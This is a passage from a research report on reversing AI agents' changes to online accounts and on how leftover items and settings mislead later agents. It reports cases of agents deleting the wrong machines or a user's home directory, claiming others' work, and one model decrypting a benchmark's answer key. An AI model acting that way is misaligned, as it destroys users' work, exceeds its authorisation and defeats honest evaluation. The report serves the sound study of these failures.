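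*WorkArena* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, used an early version of this idea for web agents. Its tasks have a teardown function that cleans up the resources they created so that they don't affect later tests. This is practical because the benchmark's developers know what each task is supposed to create. Nobody can list in advance what an exploratory session will create, so the agent would have to write the list as it explores, for instance by noting "delete address 8841" as soon as the shop confirms that the address is saved.

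*NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that accepts instructions in ordinary language, would give part of this work to the services. When a program asked a service to make a change, the service would return an undo routine and a deadline for using it. The shop might return a routine that deletes the new address, or one that cancels the trial if the agent runs it before the first charge. For an order, the deadline might be when it ships. The agent wouldn't have to work out how to reverse each change, and the user could see which changes were still reversible.

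Many shops could build much of this from functions they already have, such as deleting an address and cancelling a membership. Whether they would want to is less certain. A shop that earns money from forgotten trials has a reason not to make cancelling automatic. Providers of business software have more to gain, because a company might refuse to let agents into a system without such routines. The law could also push shops in this direction, although the EU's rule on withdrawing online doesn't require a routine that software can run. (These points about adoption are inferences.)

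Undo routines would need safeguards too, because an attacker who could trigger them might delete a real address or cancel a real order. Ding and colleagues list rollback among the new targets for attack.

### The example account under each method

The table shows how the three methods would apply to the invented shop account after the session has ended. The entries are inferences from how the methods work.

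| Change | Restoring the desktop | Returning to an earlier page | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 page views | The shop keeps them, but the browser's own list disappears | They stay, and the agent probably adds more | Works only if the shop lets customers delete their history |
| 2 cart items | Both stay | Both stay, and a replay could add more | The agent removes them |
| Trial membership | It continues | It continues | The agent cancels it, but the welcome email remains and the free offer may be gone |
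| Disabled notification | It stays off | It stays off, unless a replay happens to flip the switch again | The agent turns it on, if it knows the old setting |
| Draft | It stays | It stays, and a replay could create another | The agent discards it |
| Made-up address | It stays | It stays, and a replay could create another | The agent deletes it |

Compensating actions are the only one of the three methods that can reverse changes on the shop's server, but they are also the least automatic. A checkpoint undoes every change inside its boundary, including those nobody noticed, while compensation undoes only the changes on the list. The agent also has to revisit the cart, the address book and the settings page, and it can make mistakes there. It might delete the user's real address instead of the made-up one, so it should identify the address by its record number, not its position in the address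 book.

The best time to run the list is at the end of the session, before anyone uses what the agent left behind. Removing the two cart items is simple then, but a week later the user may have decided to keep one of them and changed its quantity to three.

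## Can the agent's changes be reversed without losing the user's?

Suppose nobody cleaned up the invented shop account at the end of the session. A week later, the user has corrected a phone number, ordered a lamp and raised the quantity of one of the agent's two cart items to three. They then find the made-up address and want to undo everything the agent did. Restoring the account to its state before the session would also undo the user's own changes. The user wants the account as it would look today if the agent had never used it and everyone else had acted as they did. Selective reversal aims to produce that state by removing the agent's changes while keeping those that the user or others made in the meantime.

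### The account as it would have been

A log of changes gives a way to define this target. Let *S* be the account just before the session, and suppose the log lists every change since then in order, with the name of whoever made it. The target is the result of starting from *S* and repeating every change except the agent's, in the same order. For the courier note, this gives *c*(*b*(*S*)), the version that undo couldn't produce. Restoring a checkpoint from before the session gives *S*, which equals the target only if nobody except the agent has changed anything since.

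The target is harder to reach when later changes depend on the agent's. In another invented example, a sales application stores a 10% discount for a customer, and an exploring agent changes it to 15%. Without noticing, the user adds a note that the customer wants deliveries on Tuesdays, then sends a quote for an item with a list price of 1,000. The application calculates the price from the stored discount, so the quote is for 850 instead of 900.

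| | Discount | User's note | Quote stored in the account | Quote the customer has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 15% | Present | 850 | 850 |
| Restoring a snapshot from before the session | 10% | Gone | Gone | 850 |
| Resetting the discount field | 10% | Present | 850 | 850 |
| Replaying the log without the agent's change | 10% | Present | 900 | 850 |

None of the three methods changes the last column. The snapshot does the most damage, because the customer then holds an offer the company has no record of. Resetting the field keeps the note and an accurate record of the quote, but the company loses 50 if the customer accepts. The replay produces the state that meets the definition, but the stored quote is now false because nobody sent one for 900. If the replay also sent the email again, the customer would have two prices to choose from. A better replay would therefore leave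 the sent quote unchanged, report that it should have been 900, and let the user decide whether to correct or honour it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone recorded that state in full, whoever restores it can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. The quote fails the last condition. The paper classes anything deliberately delivered to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

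Even with a complete log, it may be unclear what replaying a user's action should produce. If the application calculated the price, replaying the action without the discount gives 900, but if the user saw the discount and typed "850" by hand, it gives 850 again. The customer's reaction is even harder to handle, because if they accept the offer within an hour, an order and an invoice follow, and nobody can tell from a log whether they would have accepted 900. The state to restore is clear for the account's own data, but it becomes less clear as more people respond to what the agent changed.

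The agent added the item to the cart, so a strict replay without the agent's actions would remove it and leave the user's "set the quantity to three" with nothing to act on. But the user obviously wants three of them. It seems better to treat an item the user has edited as the user's own, or at least to ask before removing it.

### Snapshots and merges in a small test

Waghmare and Sufi tested what different repairs do to later work. They made an edit to a text file to stand for the agent's change, sometimes added a later edit by someone else, and then tried three ways of going back:

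- restoring the whole file from a saved copy,
- restoring it only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit,
- a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to work out which changes are the agent's.

If there was no later edit, all three methods restored the original file. If somebody had since edited a different paragraph, restoring the whole file erased that edit every time, while the merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. If both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was. The cautious method stopped whenever the file had changed at all since the agent's edit. Each case used four files that differed only in their characters and line endings, so the agreement among them adds little evidence. The cases were chosen to illustrate specific points, so the results don't show how often such conflicts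 happen.

Two results from the same study show that undoing an agent's change can remove someone else's work. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, a contributor saved a commit (a recorded set of changes) after the agent's. The command for undoing the latest commit then removed the contributor's commit from the history and kept the agent's, although the contributor's file remained on the disk. In a database, one of the agent's calls created a table, and a later writer added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent's change, but it also deleted the row. A test that only compared the database with its original state would not have detected the loss.

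In the discount example, the discount and the note are in separate fields, much like separate paragraphs, so a merge would restore the discount and keep the note. It would probably not change the quote, because it compares stored values without any information about which were derived from others. For the quote, merging is no better than resetting the discount by hand.

### Taking one step out of the middle

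In 1994, Thomas Berlage described a selective undo mechanism for programs with graphical interfaces. The program stored each action as a separate command object. To undo an old action, it ran a new command with the opposite effect on the current document and added that command to the end of the history, leaving later actions in place. The extra work fell mainly on developers, who had to write a reversing command for each kind of action and decide when it still made sense.

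Edwards and Petricek (2025), in *Baseline*, apply the same idea to structured data such as tables. They define the result of undoing an operation as what "would have happened" if it had never occurred but all later ones had. Deleting the operation from the log isn't enough, they argue, because later operations may depend on it. Other people may also have copies of the document, and they need a change they can apply to their current version.

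Their method has three steps:

1. It works out the inverse of the unwanted operation, using the state just before that operation. For a deletion, the inverse puts the item back in its old place with its old contents.
2. It adjusts the inverse to take account of each later operation. Where both affect the same value, the later operation wins.
3. It applies whatever remains of the inverse to the current document.

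The inverse of the agent's discount change is to set the discount back to 10%. If nobody has changed the discount since the agent did, the method does this and leaves the note alone. If the user has since set it to 12%, the undo has no effect, which is presumably what the user would want. Some operations depend on earlier ones. For example, adding an entry to a list requires the list to exist, and raising an item's quantity requires the item to be in the cart.

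Edwards and Petricek write that there is no objective way to check whether such rules preserve what people intended. They treat the rules as axioms and try to choose ones that avoid surprises. Two tools could therefore give different answers for the same account without either having a bug.

The method also needs a record of operations, because comparing the data before and after loses information. Edwards and Petricek give the example of moving a table column and then renaming it, which looks the same in such a comparison as deleting one column and inserting another. An agent that has only before-and-after screenshots of a shop account has the same difficulty.

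*Cassette-Editor* (2026) describes a simpler design for video editing. The user's edits and the agent's go into one shared history, with each accepted change as one step. To revert an earlier step while keeping the later ones, the agent reads the project as it was before that step, then writes a new change to the current version. No fixed rules determine which later edits depend on the old step, so the result relies on the model's judgement.

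The same editor prevents some conflicts from arising. While an agent's run is in progress, only the agent can save changes, and the editor refuses the user's manual edits and undo commands. It also refuses an agent's change that isn't based on the current version, until the agent has read the project again. Ordinary online accounts rarely have such a lock, but a user can get much of the benefit by staying out of the account while the agent explores it. (This is an inference, and it doesn't help with anything the user does afterwards.)

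### Rebuilding a server's data from its log

In 2003, Aaron Brown and David Patterson built an e-mail store that let administrators recover from a mistake or fault by replaying past requests. A program between the users and the mail server recorded each request, such as delivering a message or moving it to a folder. To make a repair, the administrator restored an earlier snapshot of the mail, fixed the problem and had the system repeat the recorded requests. The result could differ from what users had already seen. If a message that somebody had read was now missing, for example, the system left an explanation in the mailbox.

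Warp, which Ramesh Chandra and colleagues presented in 2011, makes similar repairs to web applications, mainly after attacks. It records requests to the server, the database queries they cause and what users do in their browsers, and it keeps old versions of database rows. During a repair, Warp rolls back only the affected rows and reruns only the actions that depended on them. Because it tracks these dependencies, it could in principle detect that the quote had used the wrong discount, which a merge can't do. If something a user did no longer fits the repaired page, Warp prompts the user to resolve the conflict.

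An administrator can also have Warp cancel a past page visit. This is very close to what the owner of the shop account needs, since the agent's session is a series of unwanted page visits. Warp would then recreate the user's week without those visits.

But both systems have to record activity before anyone knows a repair will be needed. Recording takes up storage and slows the server, and the recorded requests may include private messages that the provider has to protect. Repairs also take time because the server has to redo part of its earlier work. The biggest obstacle for the user is that only the provider can install such a system. Neither the user nor the company that makes the agent has access to a shop's database or its full log, and a browser history can't replace them.

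### Saving the old value before it disappears

Without the provider's log, the agent has to keep its own and save each old value before changing it, because the change may destroy the only copy. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents that work on the same data, builds this into every tool that changes something. Each tool saves the data needed to undo a change before making it, and comes with a separate script that can reverse it. For instance, before deleting a database, the tool saves the structure and all the rows.

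*CoAgent* marks external emails and payments as unrecoverable, and makes an agent wait until the agents ahead of it have finished before carrying them out. If the sales application had similarly held the quote email for an hour, and someone had noticed the discount in that time, the customer would not have seen the figure of 850.

Saving the old value doesn't guarantee that the agent can put it back. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a model 600 tasks in which it had to change an agent's configuration and write a procedure for reversing the change. The change worked in 478 tasks, but in 197 of these (41%) the procedure failed a test of whether it restored the earlier state. Asking the model to repair these procedures by the usual methods fixed none of them.

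Most of these failures occurred because the procedures could use only a fixed set of operations. For 149 of the 197 changes, Sah and colleagues' reference program found no way to undo the change with that set. When they added operations for the missing kinds of change, the model repaired 142 of the 143 cases that became solvable. The tasks concerned an agent's own settings in a test environment, not a web account, but the result suggests that if a shop has no function for restoring an old address, any agent, however capable, can only type the address in again.

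### How well agents revert their own work

OpenAI has tested a task that resembles selective reversal. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that deletion is a particular risk when an agent cleans up a workspace that users or other agents are also changing. OpenAI therefore trained its agents to reverse their own changes after long runs while protecting simulated user work, then tested this on difficult long runs. The table combines those results with the ones OpenAI added for GPT-5.5. The best possible score is 1.00.

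| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was better than GPT-5.2-Codex at avoiding destructive actions but scored lower on both reversion measures. An agent that rarely destroys anything during a normal task can evidently still be bad at reversing its own changes.

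The two columns on reversion suggest that GPT-5.5 is much better than GPT-5.4 at finding all of its own changes, but loses some of the user's work nearly as often. If perfect reversion requires that the user's work survives, as the name implies, GPT-5.4 reverted everything correctly in about a third of the runs in which it preserved that work (0.18 out of 0.53), while GPT-5.5 did so in about nine-tenths. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, so small differences may mean little.

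OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a different test in its section on accidental data destruction. The test puts a user's changes and data in the agent's way and measures whether the agent can finish a task without overwriting them. For avoiding overwrites, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.83, and the smaller models Terra and Luna 0.81 and 0.73. When the agent also had to complete the task correctly, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32.

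OpenAI notes that it gave earlier models extra cautionary instructions in these tests and trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them, so Sol's slightly lower score may be less of a step back than it seems. The new test measures how well an agent protects other people's work during a task, and it doesn't replace the reversion scores. Neither does the 0.0% that OpenAI reports in the Astra card for GPT-6 Astra's destructive actions in workplace applications, because an agent could get that result while leaving all of its own clutter in place.

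All of these reversion tests involved file workspaces, which are easier to restore than web accounts. An agent can list every file in a folder, compare each with a saved copy and write the old contents back. A web account may have settings on pages the agent never revisits and histories it can't edit, and a single change may send an email. But OpenAI deliberately chose difficult runs. Reversing six changes in a shop could be easier than untangling hours of programming, so we can't infer from a score of 0.52 how often GPT-5.5 would succeed there.

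*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), another study of coding agents, examined three command-line agents: OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. If somebody else changed a file after the agent had read it, the file-writing tools of Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overwrote that change. Claude Code's tool blocked the write until the agent had an up-to-date copy, although a shell command could still overwrite the change in all three. When real models controlled the agents, the other person's edit survived in all 99 valid runs because the agent reread the file or only added to it. Models often take more care than their tools require, but a check in the tool applies whether or not the model takes that care.

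### Who made this change?

Reversing only the agent's changes requires knowing which changes those are. When the agent shares the user's login, the user may not be able to identify them even from a complete server log. Several partial solutions exist, all inferred from how web applications usually work.

The simplest way to tell the agent's changes from the user's is to record when the agent's session starts and ends. If the user does nothing in the account during that time, most changes made then are the agent's. This method fails if the user was also shopping during the session. It also misses delayed effects, such as the charge for a trial membership the agent started, which appears 30 days later when only the user is active.

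The agent's own list of actions is more precise and can be matched with the times in the account, but it would miss autosaved drafts. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a similar limit in OpenDev, a coding agent with an undo log. The log contains only the file operations that the agent performed with its own tools, so the user's changes aren't mistaken for the agent's, but other effects of the agent's work may be missing. OpenDev undoes operations from newest to oldest and restores modified files from backups. If the user has edited a file since the agent modified it, restoring the backup would presumably erase those edits.

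Whoever keeps the list should store a copy where the agent can't alter it. *Ring-0 by Default* tested three tools, and all of them let the agent write to its own session transcript. When a session resumed, each tool loaded a correctly formatted forged entry as though the user had written it, in eight out of eight runs. A damaged or forged transcript would be a poor guide to what needs reversing.

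Unique labels, like the ones Lee and colleagues put on their test items, can't be attached to a switch or a page view, and some sites don't allow them in every field. A separate login distinguishes the agent's changes more clearly, because the application records them under another name. Business software often allows this, sometimes for the price of another member. An ordinary shop account usually has only one login, and a new account wouldn't contain the settings and records the user wants the agent to learn about.

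The agent can't rely solely on its own sense of what it has done. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 continue its staff's coding tasks, GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI rates nearly all of the overall increase in unwanted behaviour as low-severity, but this mistake matters more during a clean-up, when an agent that takes the user's half-finished letter for one of its own test drafts will discard it.

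### When the clean-up does the damage

The GPT-5.6 card describes a case from OpenAI's own use of Sol. A user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers that run on larger ones), numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

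The user had asked for a clean-up, so the answer to "Is deletion allowed?" would have been yes. The error was in identifying what to delete. An agent would make the same mistake if it couldn't find "delete address 8841" in the shop and removed the nearest match.

GPT-5.6 has also deleted files when nobody asked it to. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI confirmed "a handful" of cases in which the model tried to set a temporary directory and accidentally wiped the user's entire home directory. These users had given the model full access to their computers without a sandbox. OpenAI said it was adding safeguards and directing users towards safer permission settings.

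The GPT-5.6 card reports a more encouraging result from a test of whether coding agents mishandle a user's changes. Sol described its planned deletions and reversions more explicitly in its reasoning, which made destructive behaviour easier for a monitoring program to detect. A monitor that reads the plan before the agent acts could stop some of these deletions, but it would need to identify whose work the agent was about to delete.

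A cautious agent would clean up by the rule that Waghmare and Sufi tested on files: reverse a change only if the item is still as the agent left it. In the shop, the agent would delete the made-up address if nobody had edited it, and turn the notification back on if it was still off. It would leave the cart item at a quantity of three and ask the user about it. In the sales application, though, an agent following the same rule would reset the discount without asking about the quote, because sending the quote had not changed the 15% discount.

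## How do leftover items and settings change what the next agent does?

The next user of the invented shop account may be another agent. Two weeks after the exploratory session, the user, who has noticed nothing, asks an agent to order a box of coffee filters for home delivery, ask customer service about a late refund, and report when the filters ship. The agent finds two items in the cart, an unsent draft, a disabled notification and an address where the user has never lived. Nothing on the screen shows that an earlier agent made these changes.

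The user would probably recognise the two items as a mistake, because they would remember not wanting them. The new agent has no such memory, so it has to infer what the user wants partly from the account's contents. It may have notes from the earlier session, but those can be wrong too.

### Four mistakes on one errand

These four mistakes are inferences from how shops and agents usually work. The closest documented evidence comes from test environments.

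In the simplest case, leftover items are still in the cart when the agent adds the filters and goes to checkout, where most shops charge for everything in the cart. If the agent checks only that the filters are in the order, the user gets three products instead of one. A confirmation request that gives only the total may not help, because the user may not remember what filters cost. A request that lists every item would work better. The agent could also make the opposite mistake and empty the cart before starting, which would remove the leftovers along with anything the user had put there, such as a birthday present.

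A leftover item can mislead an agent even if nobody buys it. If a shop offers free delivery on orders over 50 euros and the leftover item brings the cart above that amount, an agent asked how much delivery of the filters alone would cost might answer "nothing". The car part that Rosset and colleagues found in a cart shows that agents leave such items behind, but nobody checked whether it affected a later order.

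The draft is more of a problem if it looks sensible. An agent that finds the word "test" in a message to customer service can guess what happened. But if the earlier agent wrote "Can I return an opened item?", the new one has good reason to think the user started the message and to add the refund question below it. Customer service then receives a question the user never asked. Ignoring every old draft would also be a mistake, because people do leave messages half-written and finishing them is often helpful.

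Because the notification is disabled, the agent finds no shipping message in the mailbox and wrongly reports that the filters are still in the warehouse. It could have checked the order page and seen that they had shipped. After a week, it might complain to the shop or order a second box.

Other settings can hide information in the same way. Suppose the earlier agent tried out the "last 30 days" filter on the order history, and the shop saved it. An agent that later uses that page to count last year's orders will undercount them, and it has no reason to doubt the total unless it notices the filter.

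The made-up address leaves the next agent with two addresses to choose from. The user asked for delivery "home", but the shop may not label either address that way. The agent could pick the first in the list or the default, which in some shops is the newest address. If it picks the made-up address and the street exists, the parcel goes to a stranger. If the street doesn't exist, the shop may reject the address, which would limit the damage. An agent that tries to tidy up could do more harm by mistaking the real address for an old one and deleting it.

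OpenAI included look-alike items in its workplace tests of GPT-6 Astra, so its testers evidently consider them a hazard. The published scores don't show how many mistakes these items caused.

### What benchmark developers do about leftovers

Developers of web benchmarks have to deal with leftovers because hundreds of tasks may use the same copy of a website. BrowserGym is a framework for running agents on several web benchmarks in the same way. In *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research*, Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues (2024) explain that WebArena and its more visual counterpart, VisualWebArena, need two precautions.

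One precaution is to restore the web servers to their initial state before testing another agent. Otherwise, the second agent might find that the first had changed the user's profile text. Another is to run some tasks in a set order, because one task can change the site so that an agent can't solve another properly. BrowserGym stores these dependencies as a graph and can schedule the tasks accordingly.

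Running tasks in the required order makes testing much slower. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues can run up to 20 tasks at once on a laptop and 50 to 100 on a server, but only two to four tasks at once on WebArena or VisualWebArena.

These precautions show that what one run leaves on a server can affect the next, but not how often this happens. A task may require an agent to change the profile text, and that change may spoil a later task. The graph can cover changes that the tasks are known to require, but not an item that an agent puts in a cart for no reason.

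An agent's leftovers can still affect its own later tasks, because the resets come between agents and not between tasks. According to a copy of WebArena's instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *WebArena*, researchers should reset the environment after all 812 tasks. If an agent saves a stray address in task 40, the address could still be there for any of the remaining 772 tasks that use the same site. Some WebArena scores may therefore be affected by what the agent itself left behind, though nobody can tell how much from the scores alone.

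*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), a paper on using models to judge agents' work, raises the same concern about changes leaking from one task to another. It traces problems in an earlier set of recorded runs to cookies and session data that had not been renewed between tasks. The researchers rewrote the benchmark code so that every task could start from a proper reset.

Researchers might skip resets to save time. In the paper's tests, running VisualWebArena's 910 tasks one after another took 2 days and 20 hours without resets and about 3 days and 19 hours with them, an increase of about a third. The rewritten code finished in just over 12 hours with resets included, about seven times as fast as the sequential run with resets.

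Newer versions of WebArena make fresh copies easier to make. *WebArena Verified* keeps the original sites in containers (isolated packages of software that researchers can start and discard). For tasks that should change something, it checks the data on the server. ServiceNow's *Environments* lists a separate container for each of six sites, each with its own control port. In February 2026, the company released versions of these containers that are up to 92% smaller, according to its *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*. Separate containers keep the shop's data apart from the forum's, but two tasks that use the same copy of the shop can still interfere with each other.

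*WEBSERV*, a system for training agents on many copies of a site at once, launches servers about five times faster and needs about 240 times less storage on WebArena's shopping, content-management and GitLab tasks. At that speed and size, researchers could give every run its own server.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that even then, supposedly independent runs can remain connected through a shared network, writable service or workspace.

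All of these solutions keep agents from encountering leftovers rather than teaching agents to cope with them. That is right for a fair test, but an agent trained and tested only on fresh copies may have had little practice with an account that nobody can reset, like the shop customer's.

### How much worse do agents do from an altered start?

The benchmark *WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on tasks with the same goal but different starting points. (This is not the Zhao who tested predictive guardrails.) It began with 111 tasks in office programs, Windows settings, websites and other software. Annotators wrote short scripts that changed the situation before the agent arrived, either by completing part of the task or by opening an unrelated tab or menu. This produced another 500 versions of the tasks, and the annotators checked that each one was still solvable.

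The table shows the share of tasks completed from the default and altered starting points, calculated from the published results for each type of software.

| Who did the tasks | Default start | Altered start | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced people | 91.9% | 83.8% | 8.1 |
| WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1 | 67.6% | 41.0% | 26.6 |
| Agent S2 with Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.0% | 31.8% | 13.2 |
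| Computer-use agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.6% | 20.0% | 19.6 |

When tasks began from an altered start, the best agent lost about four in ten of its successes, while people lost about one in eleven. Part of the drop may reflect harder tasks, since some altered starts require extra steps. But people faced the same extra steps and their success fell much less, which suggests that the agents also had trouble understanding where they were.

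The results for different kinds of change support this. The agent with GPT-5.1 completed 34.1% of tasks that started in an unrelated place and 43.1% of those with a small change, such as a different open tab. When a script had already done part of the work, the agent completed 52.1%, still below the 67.6% it achieved from the default start with more work to do. The comparison is rough because the kinds of change were not spread evenly across the applications.

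Agents often failed because they followed a plan that no longer matched the screen. For example, if the plan starts with a click to open a menu that is already open, the click closes it. Zhao and colleagues also found that agents misread partly filled fields or failed to recognise that earlier steps were already complete. This is the closest documented problem to the draft problem, although a half-filled field in a test is usually a step towards the agent's goal, unlike a leftover draft.

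WorldGUI-Agent completed more tasks when it checked the screen before each step. A component of the agent uses this check to decide whether to carry out the next step of its plan, skip it or rewrite it. With GPT-4o, the agent completed 26.0% of all tasks with this component and 19.8% without it. In the shop, a similar check before "Place order" could compare the order with the request, but the agent would have to look for anything extra as well as anything missing.

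We can't tell from these figures how much residue would lower success in an online account. Most of the altered states that Zhao and colleagues describe involve things like open menus and tabs, many of them temporary, and annotators designed them to challenge agents. GPT-5.1 is also several releases old, and newer models may do better. Residue may also cause a different kind of failure. An open menu can stop an agent from finishing, but if a cart held two extra items, the agent would order them with the rest without difficulty and report success.

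### When one user's conventions reach another

A closer parallel is an agent that serves several people and keeps information from all of them. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when such an agent applies one user's reasonable instruction to another user's request.

In their example, a hospital database contains no patients for the last calendar year and two for the past 12 months. One user asks how many patients there were "last year" and correctly gets 0. A second explains that by "last year" they mean the past 12 months and correctly gets 2. A third asks the same question as the first, without any explanation, and incorrectly gets 2. The agent kept the second user's definition without recording that it applied only to that user, so the error occurred even though nobody attacked the system or entered anything false.

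Yang and colleagues tested two ways this can happen, both with GPT-4o. In one, an agent that writes code to query clinical databases kept solved questions in a memory that all users shared. In the other, an agent in a team messaging workspace like Slack could see everyone's full conversation history.

The researchers wrote instructions that were harmless for the person giving them but could cause errors for others. They paired each instruction with up to three related tasks that the agent could solve without it. They ran each task three times with the instruction in the shared information and measured how often the output changed.

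| Data | Meaning of a term | Handling of data | Way of working | All kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (clinical) | 59.3% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 59.6% |
| eICU (clinical) | 88.9% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 70.7% |
| Slack workspace | 83.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 57.4% |

The "last year" example belongs in the first column of percentages. The second covers rules such as rounding costs to whole numbers, and the third covers procedures such as counting each patient only once. Data-handling rules did less harm in Slack, where the agent mostly wrote ordinary messages rather than calculating results.

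The rates are high partly because Yang and colleagues chose instructions that could mislead an agent and paired them with tasks where they might do so. In an ordinary office, most stored instructions would have nothing to do with the next request. The figures therefore estimate how vulnerable an agent is once it encounters a relevant leftover, not how often it encounters one.

Random variation can't explain most of the result, although some outputs might have changed anyway because a language model doesn't always give the same answer twice. When the researchers had a model remove user-specific conventions from each interaction before storing it, the Slack rate fell from 57% to 6%. Random variation would have remained after this step, so it probably accounts for no more than about six of the 57 percentage points.

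The same cleaning worked less well on the eICU data, where the rate fell only from 71% to 33%. Stored solutions in that system include code as well as text, and a convention can remain in the code after the sentence that explained it is removed. The later user often got a wrong answer with no sign of a problem.

In these tests, the information was in the agent's memory or conversation history, not in an account at an outside service, but a shop account can carry a convention from one session to another in much the same way. The made-up address was suitable only for testing a form, but the address book doesn't record that limit. The saved "last 30 days" filter is even closer to the hospital example because it changes what the next agent counts. It is not yet known whether agents would follow such a setting as readily as they followed a stored example.

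A shared memory store can also expose information directly. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study in which an agent searched a shared store and retrieved another user's entries. In experiments with invented users, separating the stores, filtering entries by owner, or checking the owner of each retrieved entry could block these leaks.

None of these measures would help a family that shares one shop login, because the shop usually records every item, draft and address under the same customer. Judging by how shared accounts work, if a parent's agent leaves an address behind, a teenager's agent can choose it the next day, and the owner check would find nothing wrong. Separate profiles would help if the shop offers them and keeps each profile's addresses and carts separate.

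### When a search becomes a web page

Some traces affect people who have never used the account. In a March 2026 post about how its model Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find obscure information on the web, Anthropic reported that some commercial websites automatically create a lasting page from a visitor's search. The page's address contains the search words, and search engines can list the page. An agent that types a guess into such a site's search box can therefore publish that guess without submitting a form or signing in.

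Agents working on the same BrowseComp question are likely to search with similar words, so one agent's searches can turn up in another's results. One agent in Anthropic's tests recognised that earlier agents had left "cached query trails on commercial websites" and that these pages weren't real matches for its question.

This is evidence from the public web that later agents encounter traces of earlier ones. But the agent interpreted the trace correctly, so the example isn't evidence that such pages mislead agents. They could still waste an agent's time. A page created from one agent's wrong guess might also look like weak support for that guess, and if other agents repeat the guess, a later agent might think several independent sources mention it.

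The effect is probably much smaller outside benchmarks. Researchers run many agents on the same BrowseComp questions, but few people would send an agent to search for the same coffee filters in the same unusual words. Privacy may matter more in ordinary use. If an agent exploring a shop's site types details from the user's life into the search box, such as "gift for sister after surgery", the site could turn the search into a public page. The user couldn't delete that page along with the search history because it wouldn't be in their account.

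The same post also describes a separate problem, leaked answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* explains that in 2 of BrowseComp's 1,266 tasks, Claude suspected that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. People had published the encrypted answers and the means of reading them on the web, so these were not traces of agents' searches.

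Anthropic later corrected Claude's multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57% after finding 11 answers that the model had reached by unintended means. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those tasks, Claude still got 8 of the 11 right. *Search-Time Data Contamination* found similar leaks in three other benchmarks, where search agents found published datasets containing the correct answers for about 3% of the questions.

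A page with a leaked answer raises an agent's score because it contains what the agent is supposed to work out. A page made from an earlier search contains only a question or a guess, which could raise or lower the score. So the corrected BrowseComp scores can't show how much the search pages affected results.

### The same errand in clean and used accounts

An experiment could measure these effects in ordinary accounts. Researchers would open several accounts at the same shop and give each the same basic history, including a real address and a few past orders. An agent would then explore half of the accounts. New agents, using the same model and instructions, would run the same errands in every account and stop just before payment. These agents would have no notes from the exploration, so any difference between the two halves would have to come from the accounts.

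The researchers would compare the contents of the final order, the delivery address, any messages and the answers to factual questions. Checking only whether the agent completed the task would be too crude, because an order for coffee filters and two unwanted items might count as a success.

Studies of account residue would also need to record how each agent reached its result. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) made 614 comparisons between clean runs and runs where information extracted from files had been deliberately corrupted. In 40.3% of them, the agents took different steps but still got the right answer, typically using about one and a half times as much text. In 15.3%, they took similar steps but got a wrong answer. A study would have to check both the steps and the answers to detect both effects. These runs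 tested faulty tables, documents, images and audio rather than account residue, but the same method would work for residue.

Mazhar and colleagues also repeated clean runs five times on 20 of their tasks to see how much the agents varied on their own. A study comparing clean and used accounts needs the same control. If two agents in identical clean accounts choose different addresses one time in ten, a difference of that size between clean and used accounts is weak evidence that leftovers affected the choice.

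The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If residue lowered success as much as the altered starts did for the best WorldGUI agent, from 68% to 41%, about 50 runs in each group would probably reveal it. If it raised the share of faulty orders from 10% to 15%, the researchers would need about 700 in each. Both figures assume independent runs, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A small study that found no difference would therefore rule out only a large effect.

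Comparing clean and used accounts would show whether earlier exploration affects the next agent, but not which leftover is responsible. To find out, researchers could place the leftovers themselves. The cart items, the draft, the disabled notification and the made-up address could each be present or absent, which gives 16 kinds of account. Each leftover would be present in half of all runs, so every run would help measure the effect of all four.

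This version would be more precise but less realistic, because the researchers would choose the leftovers themselves. It would make sense to run the realistic version first, record what the agents leave behind, and then plant the most common items in this one.

It would also be useful to test a third group, made up of explored accounts from which somebody had removed every leftover they could find before the errand. If agents did as well there as in the clean accounts, an ordinary clean-up would be enough. If they still did worse, the cause must be something the clean-up had missed or couldn't reach, such as the shop's record of the pages the first agent had viewed, which may change how the shop ranks products.

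## What happens to recommendations and search results after an agent has browsed?

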